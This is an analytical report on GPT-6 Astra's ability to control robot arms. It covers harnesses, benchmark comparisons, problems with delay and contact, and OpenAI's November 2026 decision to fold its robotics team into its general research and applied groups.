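Mossalgue suggests more informative measures for robots that work on infrastructure: which jobs the robot completes, how often a person has to intervene, and how much useful work it does between interruptions. The last two determine how many robots one person can look after:

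robots per person = (working time between interventions + time per intervention) / time per intervention

Suppose each intervention takes 3 minutes. If a robot works for 12 minutes between interventions, one person can look after at most five robots. If it works for 117 minutes, the limit rises to 40. In practice the numbers would be lower, because two robots sometimes need help at once. A customer could use this calculation to decide whether the robots save any labour, but couldn't tell that from a film of a successful task.

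OpenAI could make a demonstration far more useful by publishing the number of attempts, including failures, and how long the robot took compared with a person. It should also disclose whether anyone steered the robot remotely, because viewers can't tell from a video whether a policy or a person is moving the arms. For a humanoid with legs, the number of falls per hundred hours of work would also help, since a fall can injure someone or break an expensive actuator.

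## GPT-6 Astra controlling robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a general-purpose model and demonstrated it doing computer work such as 3D modelling. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was strikingly good, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Astra could specify exactly where the gripper should go, whereas the language model OpenAI had supplied to Figure could only choose among movements that Figure had trained.

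Nobody outside OpenAI can check the common claim that Astra controls robots without robot-specific training. OpenAI had been recording robot arms for about 19 months before Astra's release and could have used some of the recordings to train it. But the outside groups that tested Astra used it as OpenAI supplied it, so a robot's owner at least doesn't have to train it further.

### From a camera image to a movement

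A language model needs a harness to control a robot. This is software that sends it camera images, offers it a set of tools and carries out the commands it returns. Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, describe the harness they built at the company Luma AI. Asked to put a banana in a bowl, Astra would work through it like this:

1. Astra receives the instruction and the camera images. It writes a short plan and names the objects to find.
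2. SAM 3.1, a separate image model, outlines the banana and the bowl in each picture. Depth cameras, which also measure distance, turn the outlines into positions, heights and orientations in three dimensions.
3. Astra calls a tool to move the gripper to a chosen position and angle, perhaps 10 cm above the banana.
4. A conventional motion controller moves the joints and reports the result. It refuses if the arm can't reach the position.
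5. Astra receives new images and measurements, then makes its next call.

The other tools set the gripper's opening, change which objects SAM looks for, update the plan and end the attempt. Pikus and colleagues left out a ready-made "grasp" tool because they found that such shortcuts help at first but limit what the model can eventually do.

Astra corrects errors by repeating this loop. If the fingers close beside the banana, the next measurement shows the banana still on the table, and Astra can try a different angle. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports episodes in which the researchers disturbed the robot's vision or movements and Astra revised its judgement of where things were. The researchers selected these episodes, so it is unclear how often this works. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) warns that Astra may not notice when the scene no longer matches its plan.

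Other harnesses give Astra less help. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes one in which Astra gets images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the state of the robot's joints, and feedback on its last command. Astra has only two tools, one of which is for giving up, and can make at most 100 decisions per attempt.

A model can also write a program that controls the robot. Nvidia's ASPIRE, a different system from the one in its Astranomy study, works this way. According to ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), the agent writes the code, runs it and searches a record of images, possible grasps and planned paths for the step that failed. It then repairs the code and saves what worked for later tasks. With Astra, ASPIRE succeeded on 99% of LIBERO-Pro, a set of 80 simulated tasks. Much of ASPIRE's strength comes from this debugging. *When the World Is the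 Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from before Astra's release in which the execution records and the library of saved skills together raised average success from 14% to 62%.

### How a vision-language-action model differs

A vision-language-action model can output gripper positions too. Google made the first one, RT-2, in 2023 by taking an existing model and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The difference from Astra lies in where the skill comes from and how often the model acts:

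movement = policy(current images, instruction), several times a second

tool call = Astra(images, instruction, earlier calls and their results), every 20 seconds or so

In simplified terms, the robot model reacts quickly but keeps little record of what it has tried. Astra can take a failed grasp into account, but it reacts slowly and depends on other software to find objects and move joints.

Pikus and colleagues found an example of what the specialised training leaves out. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model from the Allen Institute for AI, put a Rubik's Cube into a bowl in all three trials. Asked to put the cube behind the bowl, it failed all three times and often put the cube inside. When asked to put exactly three bananas in a bin, it kept adding more. Qwen 3.6 27B, a small general-purpose model, produced plans that named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated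 scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. Astra was good at both planning and movement commands.

### Nvidia's results on RoboLab-120

Nvidia's study, *Astranomy*, tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks with written instructions. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the tasks test whether a robot can recognise objects, understand relations between them and follow a procedure. The robot was a simulated DROID, a standard one-armed research set-up.

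Nvidia ran Astra in two ways, according to Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026). In direct control, Astra generated the movements itself and succeeded 66.3% of the time. As an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it succeeded 74.8% of the time. Codex lets a model work through a long series of steps, run programs and inspect the results. Astra may not have written robot code, however, since the mirror experiments also ran through Codex and gave it only two tools. The agent used an average of 30.9 million tokens per attempt, compared with 160,000 for direct control.

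The table converts each success rate into an equivalent number of tasks. It includes a separate test of Astra from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* and a result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that Li and colleagues report.

| Controller | Success rate | Equivalent tasks out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, as an agent | 85.6% | 103 |
| Astra, as an agent in Codex (Nvidia) | 74.8% | 90 |
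| Astra, ten times the standard budget (separate test) | 69.2% | 83 |
| Astra, direct control (Nvidia) | 66.3% | 80 |
| Astra, standard budget (separate test) | 57.1% | 69 |
| Lakeside, best specialised policy | 51.0% | 61 |
| Praxis-1, specialised policy from Runway | 46.2% | 55 |
| π0.5, specialised policy from Physical Intelligence | 28.0% | 34 |

Nvidia's agent beat Lakeside by 23.8 percentage points, or about 29 tasks, with 30 failures to Lakeside's 59. Direct control alone accounts for about 18 of those 29 tasks, so most of the lead doesn't depend on Codex.

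The specialised policies on the official leaderboard each made 1,200 attempts, ten per task. Nvidia must also have run at least some tasks more than once, because 74.8% of 120 isn't a whole number. If it gave every task the same number of attempts, four is the smallest number that produces 74.8%, which would make 480 in total. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.748 × 0.252 / 480) = 0.039

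or about 4 points either way. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a lead of nearly 24 points.

Codex made the last ten or so tasks very expensive. An attempt cost an average of $36.40 with the agent and $1.96 with direct control. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent would succeed 85 more times and cost $34,440 more, which is about $405 for each extra success.

### Whether the comparison is even-handed

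The comparison favours Astra in several ways, most importantly in the budget for each attempt. In the separate test, a tenfold increase over the standard budget raised Astra's score from 57.1% to 69.2%. At the standard budget, Astra's lead over Lakeside would be 6 points, or about seven tasks. That test used a different harness, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to Nvidia's study, but a large part of the 24-point lead may come from letting Astra work for longer.

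The benchmark also suits a general-purpose model. Astra could have learned to recognise objects, understand "behind" and follow a procedure from text and pictures. RoboLab-120 isn't organised around force or speed, where specialised policies would have a better chance. A household robot does need to understand instructions, though, and Astra did about as well with vague instructions as with standard ones, according to Huxiu.

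Depth information is another possible advantage. A simulator can provide the exact distance to every point in a scene, while a real depth camera makes errors, especially on glass and shiny metal. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of robot agents based on GPT-6 models, cites a review comment on the use of simulator depth in agents' benchmark entries. Real robots can carry depth cameras, so using depth isn't unfair in itself, but an agent that relies on perfect depth may lose more performance in the real world than a policy that works from ordinary images.

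Astra's price and size are also disadvantages. Runway told users that Praxis-1 can run on a computer inside the robot, whereas Astra needs a data centre. RoboLab-120 is good evidence that Astra can work out how to do more tasks than the specialised policies, but poor evidence about which model a factory should install.

Gemini's result shows that the advantage isn't unique to OpenAI, but not all language models share it. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash with the same interface as Astra on another benchmark, RoboDojo, and both did much worse. Astra succeeded only 22.48% of the time across RoboDojo's 42 tasks, but still scored higher than all 40 public policies in the comparison.

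### Bananas, puzzle pieces and stationery

The reported 10% success rate comes from a test in which Astra had to fit a round puzzle piece into its recess. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), it succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials, but put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20. Robocurve, a group that evaluates robot models, probably ran the test. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) lists a report on Astra that Robocurve published on 4 September, a day after the release, and Williams links the group to trials with blocks. The 10% figure is a rough estimate, because two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 30%, but the difference between the two tasks is far too large to be chance.

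Robocurve also created StationeryBench, according to the references in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026). The benchmark's five tasks require two arms to handle objects found on a desk. Astra succeeded in 7 of 100 attempts and MolmoAct2 in none. Astra's average score for partial progress was 46, compared with 12 for MolmoAct2, so Astra often got well into a task before failing.

The results from Pikus and colleagues look very different. They recreated ten RoboLab-120 tasks with real arms and ran 30 trials with each system.

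| Test | Controller | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Block into a bowl | Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Round puzzle piece into a recess | Astra | 2 of 20 |
| StationeryBench | Astra | 7 of 100 |
| StationeryBench | MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 |
| Ten recreated RoboLab-120 tasks | Astra, Luma AI's harness | 29 of 30 |
| Ten recreated RoboLab-120 tasks | Astra, Robocurve's harness | 11 of 30 |
| Ten recreated RoboLab-120 tasks | MolmoAct2 | 10 of 30 |

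These trials show that Astra can also succeed outside simulation. With Luma AI's harness, it did at least as well on real arms as on a simulated two-armed version of the full benchmark, where it scored 72.2%, although the ten tasks in these trials may have been easier than average.

Astra's success depended heavily on the harness. It did hardly better than MolmoAct2 in Robocurve's harness but almost never failed in Luma AI's. A success rate therefore measures the model and its harness together. The difference also means that people with robotics expertise still did an important part of the work, even though they didn't train Astra. Pikus and colleagues had an interest in making their own harness look good, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 18 trials in 30.

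*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, however, describes trials on real robots that had to be stopped because of unsafe actions. It concludes that a high benchmark score doesn't establish safe physical control.

### Why precise contact is difficult

A block can land anywhere in a bowl. A puzzle piece has to line up with its recess, and if it is a little off, it catches on the rim. The force then depends on how far the controller tries to push the gripper past the point of contact. For a simple position controller,

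force = stiffness × distance past the contact

If the arm's stiffness is 5 newtons per millimetre and Astra commands a position 2 mm below the rim, the piece presses on the rim with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A person would feel this at once and slide the piece until it dropped in, but Astra gets no information until the movement is over.

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot maker Galbot found the same weakness in a harder setting. Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it directly controlled a robot hand turning an object. OpenAI's first robotics team had trained a much faster policy for this kind of movement.

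Force sensors and a fast controller that limits pressure would help, and neither requires a different general-purpose model. Better perception would also help with alignment. Pikus and colleagues trained a small model that stood a test tube in a rack, even though no camera had a view of the hole at the moment of placement. This kind of system can therefore place objects precisely, but one success isn't enough to establish how reliably it does so.

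### The delay between decisions

In Nvidia's study, one direct call to Astra took 18.56 seconds on average. The delay does no harm if the objects stay still. If they move, the robot acts on an old position, and the error is

distance moved = speed × delay

A mug sliding at 1 cm a second moves almost 19 cm during one call, compared with 1 mm during the response time of a policy that takes a tenth of a second.

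Balance is even more demanding. In Galbot's simulation of a walking humanoid, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls of nearly 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes of waiting. The simulator's physics paused during every call, whereas a real humanoid would have fallen before the first answer arrived. In another test that Huxiu describes, Astra controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands a second and lasted five seconds.

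Ordinary factory work is also too fast for Astra. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that a BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, enough for two direct calls to Astra. In the real-arm trials by Pikus and colleagues, Astra needed 19 turns, 397 seconds and $4.87 for an average task. It would have to become nearly eleven times faster to keep up with the BMW line. The Huxiu article also mentions an attempt to put a pen in a holder that took four hours and cost $55. Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Williams that Astra was "currently" not very useful, although its abilities had shocked people in the field.

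### A slow model directing fast controllers

The usual reply is that Astra can decide every few seconds what to do, while a local controller handles the small movements and reacts hundreds of times a second. Every harness already divides the work this way to some extent, because conventional software moves the joints. Figure's Helix used a similar division, though its large network was far faster than Astra.

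For difficult movements, the local controller can be a trained policy. Galbot had Astra correct the target and get the gripper into a good starting position before π0.5 took over. This combination succeeded 48% of the time on selected RoboDojo tasks. With Astra directing a trained policy, a robot hand completed five of ten trials. Astra, working with controllers that could already move the whole body, beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

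Astra can also supervise a robot's control policy instead of controlling the robot directly. Huxiu reports a test in which Astra checked the actions proposed by a vision-language-action model, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new training data. The robot still failed about three times in four.

The reply answers much of the objection about delay, since a local controller can keep a humanoid upright while Astra plans the next action. But if something unexpected requires a new plan, such as the mug falling and breaking, the robot has to stop and wait. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, also pointed out to Williams that a robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

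The reply is also a partial retreat from the original claim. π0.5 and the whole-body controllers were trained for robots, so if Astra needs them for walking, gripping and precise contact, robotics still needs specialised models, even if a general-purpose model directs them. According to Huxiu, most participants at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected both kinds of model to keep a role. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

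Pikus and colleagues offer a third possibility: teaching a small general-purpose model to control a robot. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B on 40 simple tasks in simulation, using reinforcement learning, and called the result ZAP. In a pick-and-place task, for example, the model earned small rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting the object, and a much larger one for finishing. The training used no real robot data and no examples from Astra.

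| | Astra | ZAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real-arm trials completed | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Two-armed version of RoboLab-120 | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Time per real task | 397 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Cost per real task | $4.87 | $0.29 |

The share of ZAP's movement commands that were correct rose from 36% to 85%, while its understanding of the tasks hardly changed. This supports OpenAI's view that general pre-training supplies much of what a robot needs. But it weakens the idea that whoever has the largest model will dominate robotics, because a modest amount of robot-specific practice made up for the difference in size. ZAP still takes about six seconds a turn, which is too slow to respond to sudden events such as a falling mug.

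### Data from the place where the robot works

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, made a different objection. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises his argument that companies with robots on factory floors collect physical data about those particular sites, which general datasets can't reproduce. For example, a part may stick to its tray in humid weather, or one gripper may slip on a certain coating. Astra has no way to learn these details before it is deployed at a site, however much data it was trained on.

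Astra might learn while it works, though. Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University gave it a video of a person doing a new task, and it copied the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. RoboICL, one of the methods that *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reviews, combines demonstrations with a lasting memory of earlier interactions. However, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* found that one demonstration from a different layout lowered Astra's overall success rate. A mismatched example can evidently mislead the model, which supports Tedrake's view.

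Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in November that comes close to addressing this question. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. The notes could record that a part sticks or that a gripper needs to approach from the left. They are much less suited to recording how a slipping part feels, so Tedrake's objection is strongest for the contact-heavy work that is already hardest for Astra.

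## The separate team is dissolved, November 2026

In November 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Shao that the company had broken up its robotics team. The robotics researchers had moved to the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff had moved to Applied, a larger organisation that reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The spokesperson called robotics a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision and presented the change as a way to make faster progress.

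| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on robot models | Robotics team | Main research group, under Chen |
| Applied robotics | Robotics team | Applied, under Brockman |
| Robot hardware | Robotics team | Applied, under Brockman |
| Data-collection laboratory | Robotics team | Not disclosed |

OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the team's budget and computing power, according to 凤凰网科技. It also hasn't disclosed how many people it moved or when, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026).

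The change seems to have been recent. OpenAI had registered a booth at that week's Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin, Texas, and the conference app and floor plan still listed it. Shao found booth 208 empty, with no OpenAI logo. OpenAI's careers page still listed jobs under a Robotics team on 28 October, so the reorganisation probably took effect between then and 13 November, though a careers page can be a few weeks out of date.

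David Schnurr, the OpenAI engineer who pointed to the 15 open robotics jobs, wrote on X that the company was still working on robotics. 钟 noted that OpenAI had more than 800 openings in total, so robotics accounted for less than 2% of them. The share had been the same in late October, so it is weak evidence about the reorganisation. Another user asked Schnurr whether OpenAI really meant to put Astra directly in charge of physical control, and got no answer.

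### OpenAI's explanation

The spokesperson told Shao that at the start of 2026 OpenAI's researchers had expected to advance robotics by building on what models such as Sora had learned about the physical world. Since then, the spokesperson said, the company's general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved directly applicable to robots. OpenAI gave this as its reason for moving the researchers to the teams that work on general models.

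If the finding is right, the move makes sense. A researcher who wants a general-purpose model to handle objects better has to influence how OpenAI trains it, for example by adding robot recordings to the training data, which is much easier from inside the group that trains it. A separate team with its own model would also have to keep up with every new general-purpose model, and these can improve very quickly. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic reported on 9 November that its Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for Astra in the same set-up. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the results came out too late to have prompted OpenAI's decision, but they illustrate what a specialised team would be competing with.

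OpenAI changed its mind quickly. On 31 May, Altman was still describing the team as an outgrowth of world-simulation research, and the Fortune report came ten weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI could test Astra long before releasing it, but it has published no such tests. Outsiders therefore have to judge the decision by other groups' results, which were strong in simulation and mixed on real robots.

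The explanation also doesn't account for moving the hardware engineers into Applied. A discovery about models is a good reason to move the people who train them, but not the engineers who design gears and sensors. Perhaps OpenAI needed somewhere to put those engineers once the researchers had left. It may also have wanted them closer to the people who turn research into products.

### Robotics as one use of a general model

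Guanya Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, had heard about the reorganisation before Shao's article came out. Shi took it as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem". On this view, robots are an application built on general intelligence, just as separate tools for programmers, lawyers and financial analysts now run on one frontier model. OpenAI's own explanation matches Shi's interpretation.

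The comparison with coding tools doesn't rule out specialised training. OpenAI made the first Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and it could likewise train a general-purpose model further on the recordings from San Francisco. Robotics work would then no longer need its own foundation model, but would still need robot data and people who know how to use it.

The comparison is weaker for running the model, because a coding tool can answer slowly and try again if the program crashes. Kommersant's *OpenAI распустила команду робототехники и сделала ставку на GPT* (2026) lists delay and the need for a constant internet connection among the limits of OpenAI's approach. O'Shei would leave high-level planning to the cloud but insists on keeping predictable control loops and safety rules on the machine itself.

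People in the robotics industry told 宋 much the same. They agreed that GPT models help with robotics, but not that they can replace models trained for robots. Many presumably work for companies that sell or train such models, so their view is unsurprising. Still, the Astra results support it for tasks that need precise contact or fast reactions.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is a more interesting witness because Unitree trains its own robot models. In October, after connecting GPT-6 to a range of Unitree's robots, Wang said the results had exceeded expectations and that his biggest mistake of the past decade and more was not believing in AI enough. One of the robots painted a picture, changing colours and rinsing the brush, without special training. The results support Shi's reading, but Wang also described its main limit on 5 November, saying that the best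 models still tend to get stuck on the last few millimetres when fitting parts together.

### Trimming costs before a share listing

OpenAI also had strong reasons to spend less at the time of the reorganisation. Its adjusted operating loss reportedly reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It was trying to close a new funding round and preparing for a possible initial public offering in early 2027. Investors would want it to concentrate on a few products that make money.

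OpenAI's management had been asking for this for some time. Shao reports that Altman told the company in 2025 to abandon "side quests". 宋 reports that Fidji Simo, who headed the applications business, gave employees a similar message in March 2026. OpenAI closed Sora that same month.

There is also more direct evidence that the cost of robotics worried Altman. He had considered running robotics and consumer hardware as separate businesses that could raise money from outside investors, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网科技. OpenAI didn't go ahead, partly because it might still have had to include these businesses in its own accounts, as a company generally must with any business it controls. If OpenAI controlled a robot company that lost $1 billion in a year, the loss would appear in OpenAI's operating result even if other investors had supplied all the cash.

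But breaking up the team can't have saved much by itself. A quarterly loss of $10.9 billion is about $118 million a day. If the team had 300 people and each cost $700,000 a year, including equipment, the total would be $210 million a year, which OpenAI was losing in less than two days. Both the headcount and the cost per person are guesses, because OpenAI has published neither. OpenAI also spoke only of moving people, and it still has to pay them.

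Any substantial saving would have to come from work OpenAI has stopped. Training a separate foundation model for robots takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI was short of when it closed Sora. 凤凰网科技 argues that by using a general-purpose model, the robotics researchers can benefit from training that OpenAI pays for anyway. Mass-producing a humanoid would cost far more than designing one, but OpenAI hasn't said it has dropped or postponed production.

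The order of events suggests that money was not the whole reason. Altman's instruction, Simo's message and the idea of a separate company all came before the hiring drive that began on 31 May. OpenAI knew it had to focus, closed Sora, and then expanded robotics and gave it Sora's researchers. In the summer of 2026, management evidently didn't regard robots as a side quest. Something changed in the next five months. Astra is the obvious explanation, although the approaching share listing is another possibility.

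OpenAI also merged other specialised teams into larger groups that year. In July it combined its safety group with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August it dissolved Preparedness, the team that monitored catastrophic risks from AI, and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Astra's skill with a robot arm can't explain either change. OpenAI seems to have developed a general preference for fewer separate teams, which probably made it easier to break up the robotics team too.

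### How both explanations could be true

宋 thinks technical progress and financial pressure may both have led OpenAI to dissolve the team, and this is the most convincing account. Astra gave OpenAI a reason to doubt that it needed a separate robot model. A company with plenty of spare money and computing power might have kept the team anyway, in case general-purpose models stalled on precise or fast tasks. This precaution was harder for OpenAI to justify because it was losing billions and preparing to sell shares.

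The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI mainly wanted better robot models, it should keep recording robot data and use it to train its general-purpose models. If it mainly wanted to save money, it is most likely to cut the data laboratory and the hardware jobs, because they are expensive and a general-purpose model can be trained without them. Neither had visibly happened by early December.

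宋 also warns against treating the 2020 closure as proof that OpenAI makes such decisions well. Leaving robotics for language models worked very well, but the 2026 decision rests on different evidence.

### Researchers and hardware engineers in separate groups

In November OpenAI put its robot hardware specialists and its model specialists under different executives. In June it had been recruiting for a team that would develop robots and their models together, and had even advertised an actuator design job under its Research department. 小波 argued in September that this joint development was the point of the whole hiring drive, because a robot model can't exist independently of a body and the two have to improve in the same cycle.

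Suppose hardware engineers choose a softer rubber for a fingertip with a new touch sensor so that it grips better. The sensor now gives lower readings for the same force, and the policy, which learned from the old readings, starts squeezing too hard. In a single team, the people who trained the policy would probably hear about the rubber before anyone fitted it. They could ask for a different sensor or record new data, and one manager could choose between the two. With two groups, the engineers may find out only when the robot crushes something, and the researchers may be busy with an unrelated general-purpose model.

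Both executives also have plenty of other work. Axios, citing The Information, reported in March that Chen was taking on responsibility for safety and Brockman for security, so that Altman could focus on raising money and obtaining computing resources. OpenAI hasn't named anyone below Altman to lead robotics as a whole.

In some ways the new arrangement resembles OpenAI's agreement with Figure, which also separated work on the model from work on the body. OpenAI's groups are in a better position than the two companies were, because they don't compete with each other, they can share every recording, and the hardware staff can see the model before its release. Researchers and engineers can also keep working in the same laboratory while reporting to different managers.

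How much the split matters depends on the kind of model OpenAI uses. Astra painted with a cheap arm that wasn't designed for it. If a model needs only camera images and a tool for moving the gripper, the hardware group can treat the model almost as a finished component, and the researchers don't need to know mechanical details such as which gears are in the elbow. 凤凰网科技 suggests that OpenAI's laboratory and hardware could then be used mainly to test general-purpose models on real robots.

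This works less well for touch and force, because a model can't use a sensation that wasn't in its training data. Astra also performs worst in these areas, and OpenAI had been hiring sensor and actuator specialists for them. The reorganisation will therefore probably help with recognising objects and planning tasks, but make it harder to build a hand that can fit a plug into a socket. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving one person authority over both groups' work on the robot.

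### How rival companies approach the problem

Google DeepMind uses a general reasoning model alongside a specialised one. On 10 November it described a trial with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, in Mercedes-Benz factories in Germany and Hungary. The robot moved metal brackets from a bin into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the robot's progress through the task. Another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, was trained on robot movements and controlled the arms and hands. Google also used its general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon to build simulations and analyse failures.

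Google reported a 96% success rate in a limited trial, but gave no figures for cost or for breakdowns over long periods. Still, the trial involved real factory work, and OpenAI has published no comparable result.

Nvidia is working on adapting specialised models with little data and computing. Its GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks for which it had no training on the robot being used. Nvidia then gave it five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of recordings, and trained it further for about half an hour on a single consumer graphics card, which raised the success rate to 95%. All 50 tasks together needed less than two and a half hours of robot data, so a company could adapt a specialised model to its own factory without a laboratory like OpenAI's. For cable and charger plugs, Nvidia added reinforcement learning on real robots and reached success rates of 94% and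 96%.

Unitree connects its robots to GPT-6 but continues to train its own model, for which it has used about 2,500 hours of data from real robots. Anthropic is closest to OpenAI's new position, since the robot results it published in November come from Claude, its general-purpose model. It showed Claude using robot arms to unscrew a bottle cap, paint, and solve a Rubik's Cube. The first OpenAI team's robot hand had also solved a Rubik's Cube, but its task was a little harder because it had to turn the cube with the fingers of one hand.

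Google's arrangement seems the safest of these, though it is also the most expensive to maintain. Google can drop its specialised model if general-purpose models learn to handle precise contact, and keep using it if they don't. OpenAI's approach would be similar if its researchers later trained a smaller, faster robot model from a general-purpose one, which the company has not ruled out.

### Developments after the announcement

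By early December, no reports of departures among the robotics staff had appeared, and OpenAI had not announced a new role for Aditya Ramesh, who had led the team. His background in image and video generation might fit Chen's research group, but this is speculation.

The job listings stayed up at first after the announcement. On 14 November 凤凰网科技 found openings for work on robots' onboard computers, control software, and motors and actuators. A day later 宋 found a robotics job paying up to $485,000 still on the careers page, though listings found so soon after the announcement prove little.

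The status of the humanoid is less clear than some reports suggest. Shao writes that OpenAI is developing one and that Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027, but both points come from statements made before the reorganisation became public. The spokesperson's new commitment was to "general-purpose robots", which need not be humanoids. According to 凤凰网科技, the San Francisco laboratory had a humanoid-like machine in January, though the staff did most of their recording with robot arms. OpenAI hasn't said whether work on a prototype will change.

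The next evidence of whether the hardware work survived the move to Applied may come from OpenAI's suppliers, since a large order for robot parts would show that it had. In January, OpenAI sent American manufacturers a request for proposals that covered motors, gearboxes and power electronics for robots. The company planned to choose suppliers in 2027 and has disclosed no contracts so far.
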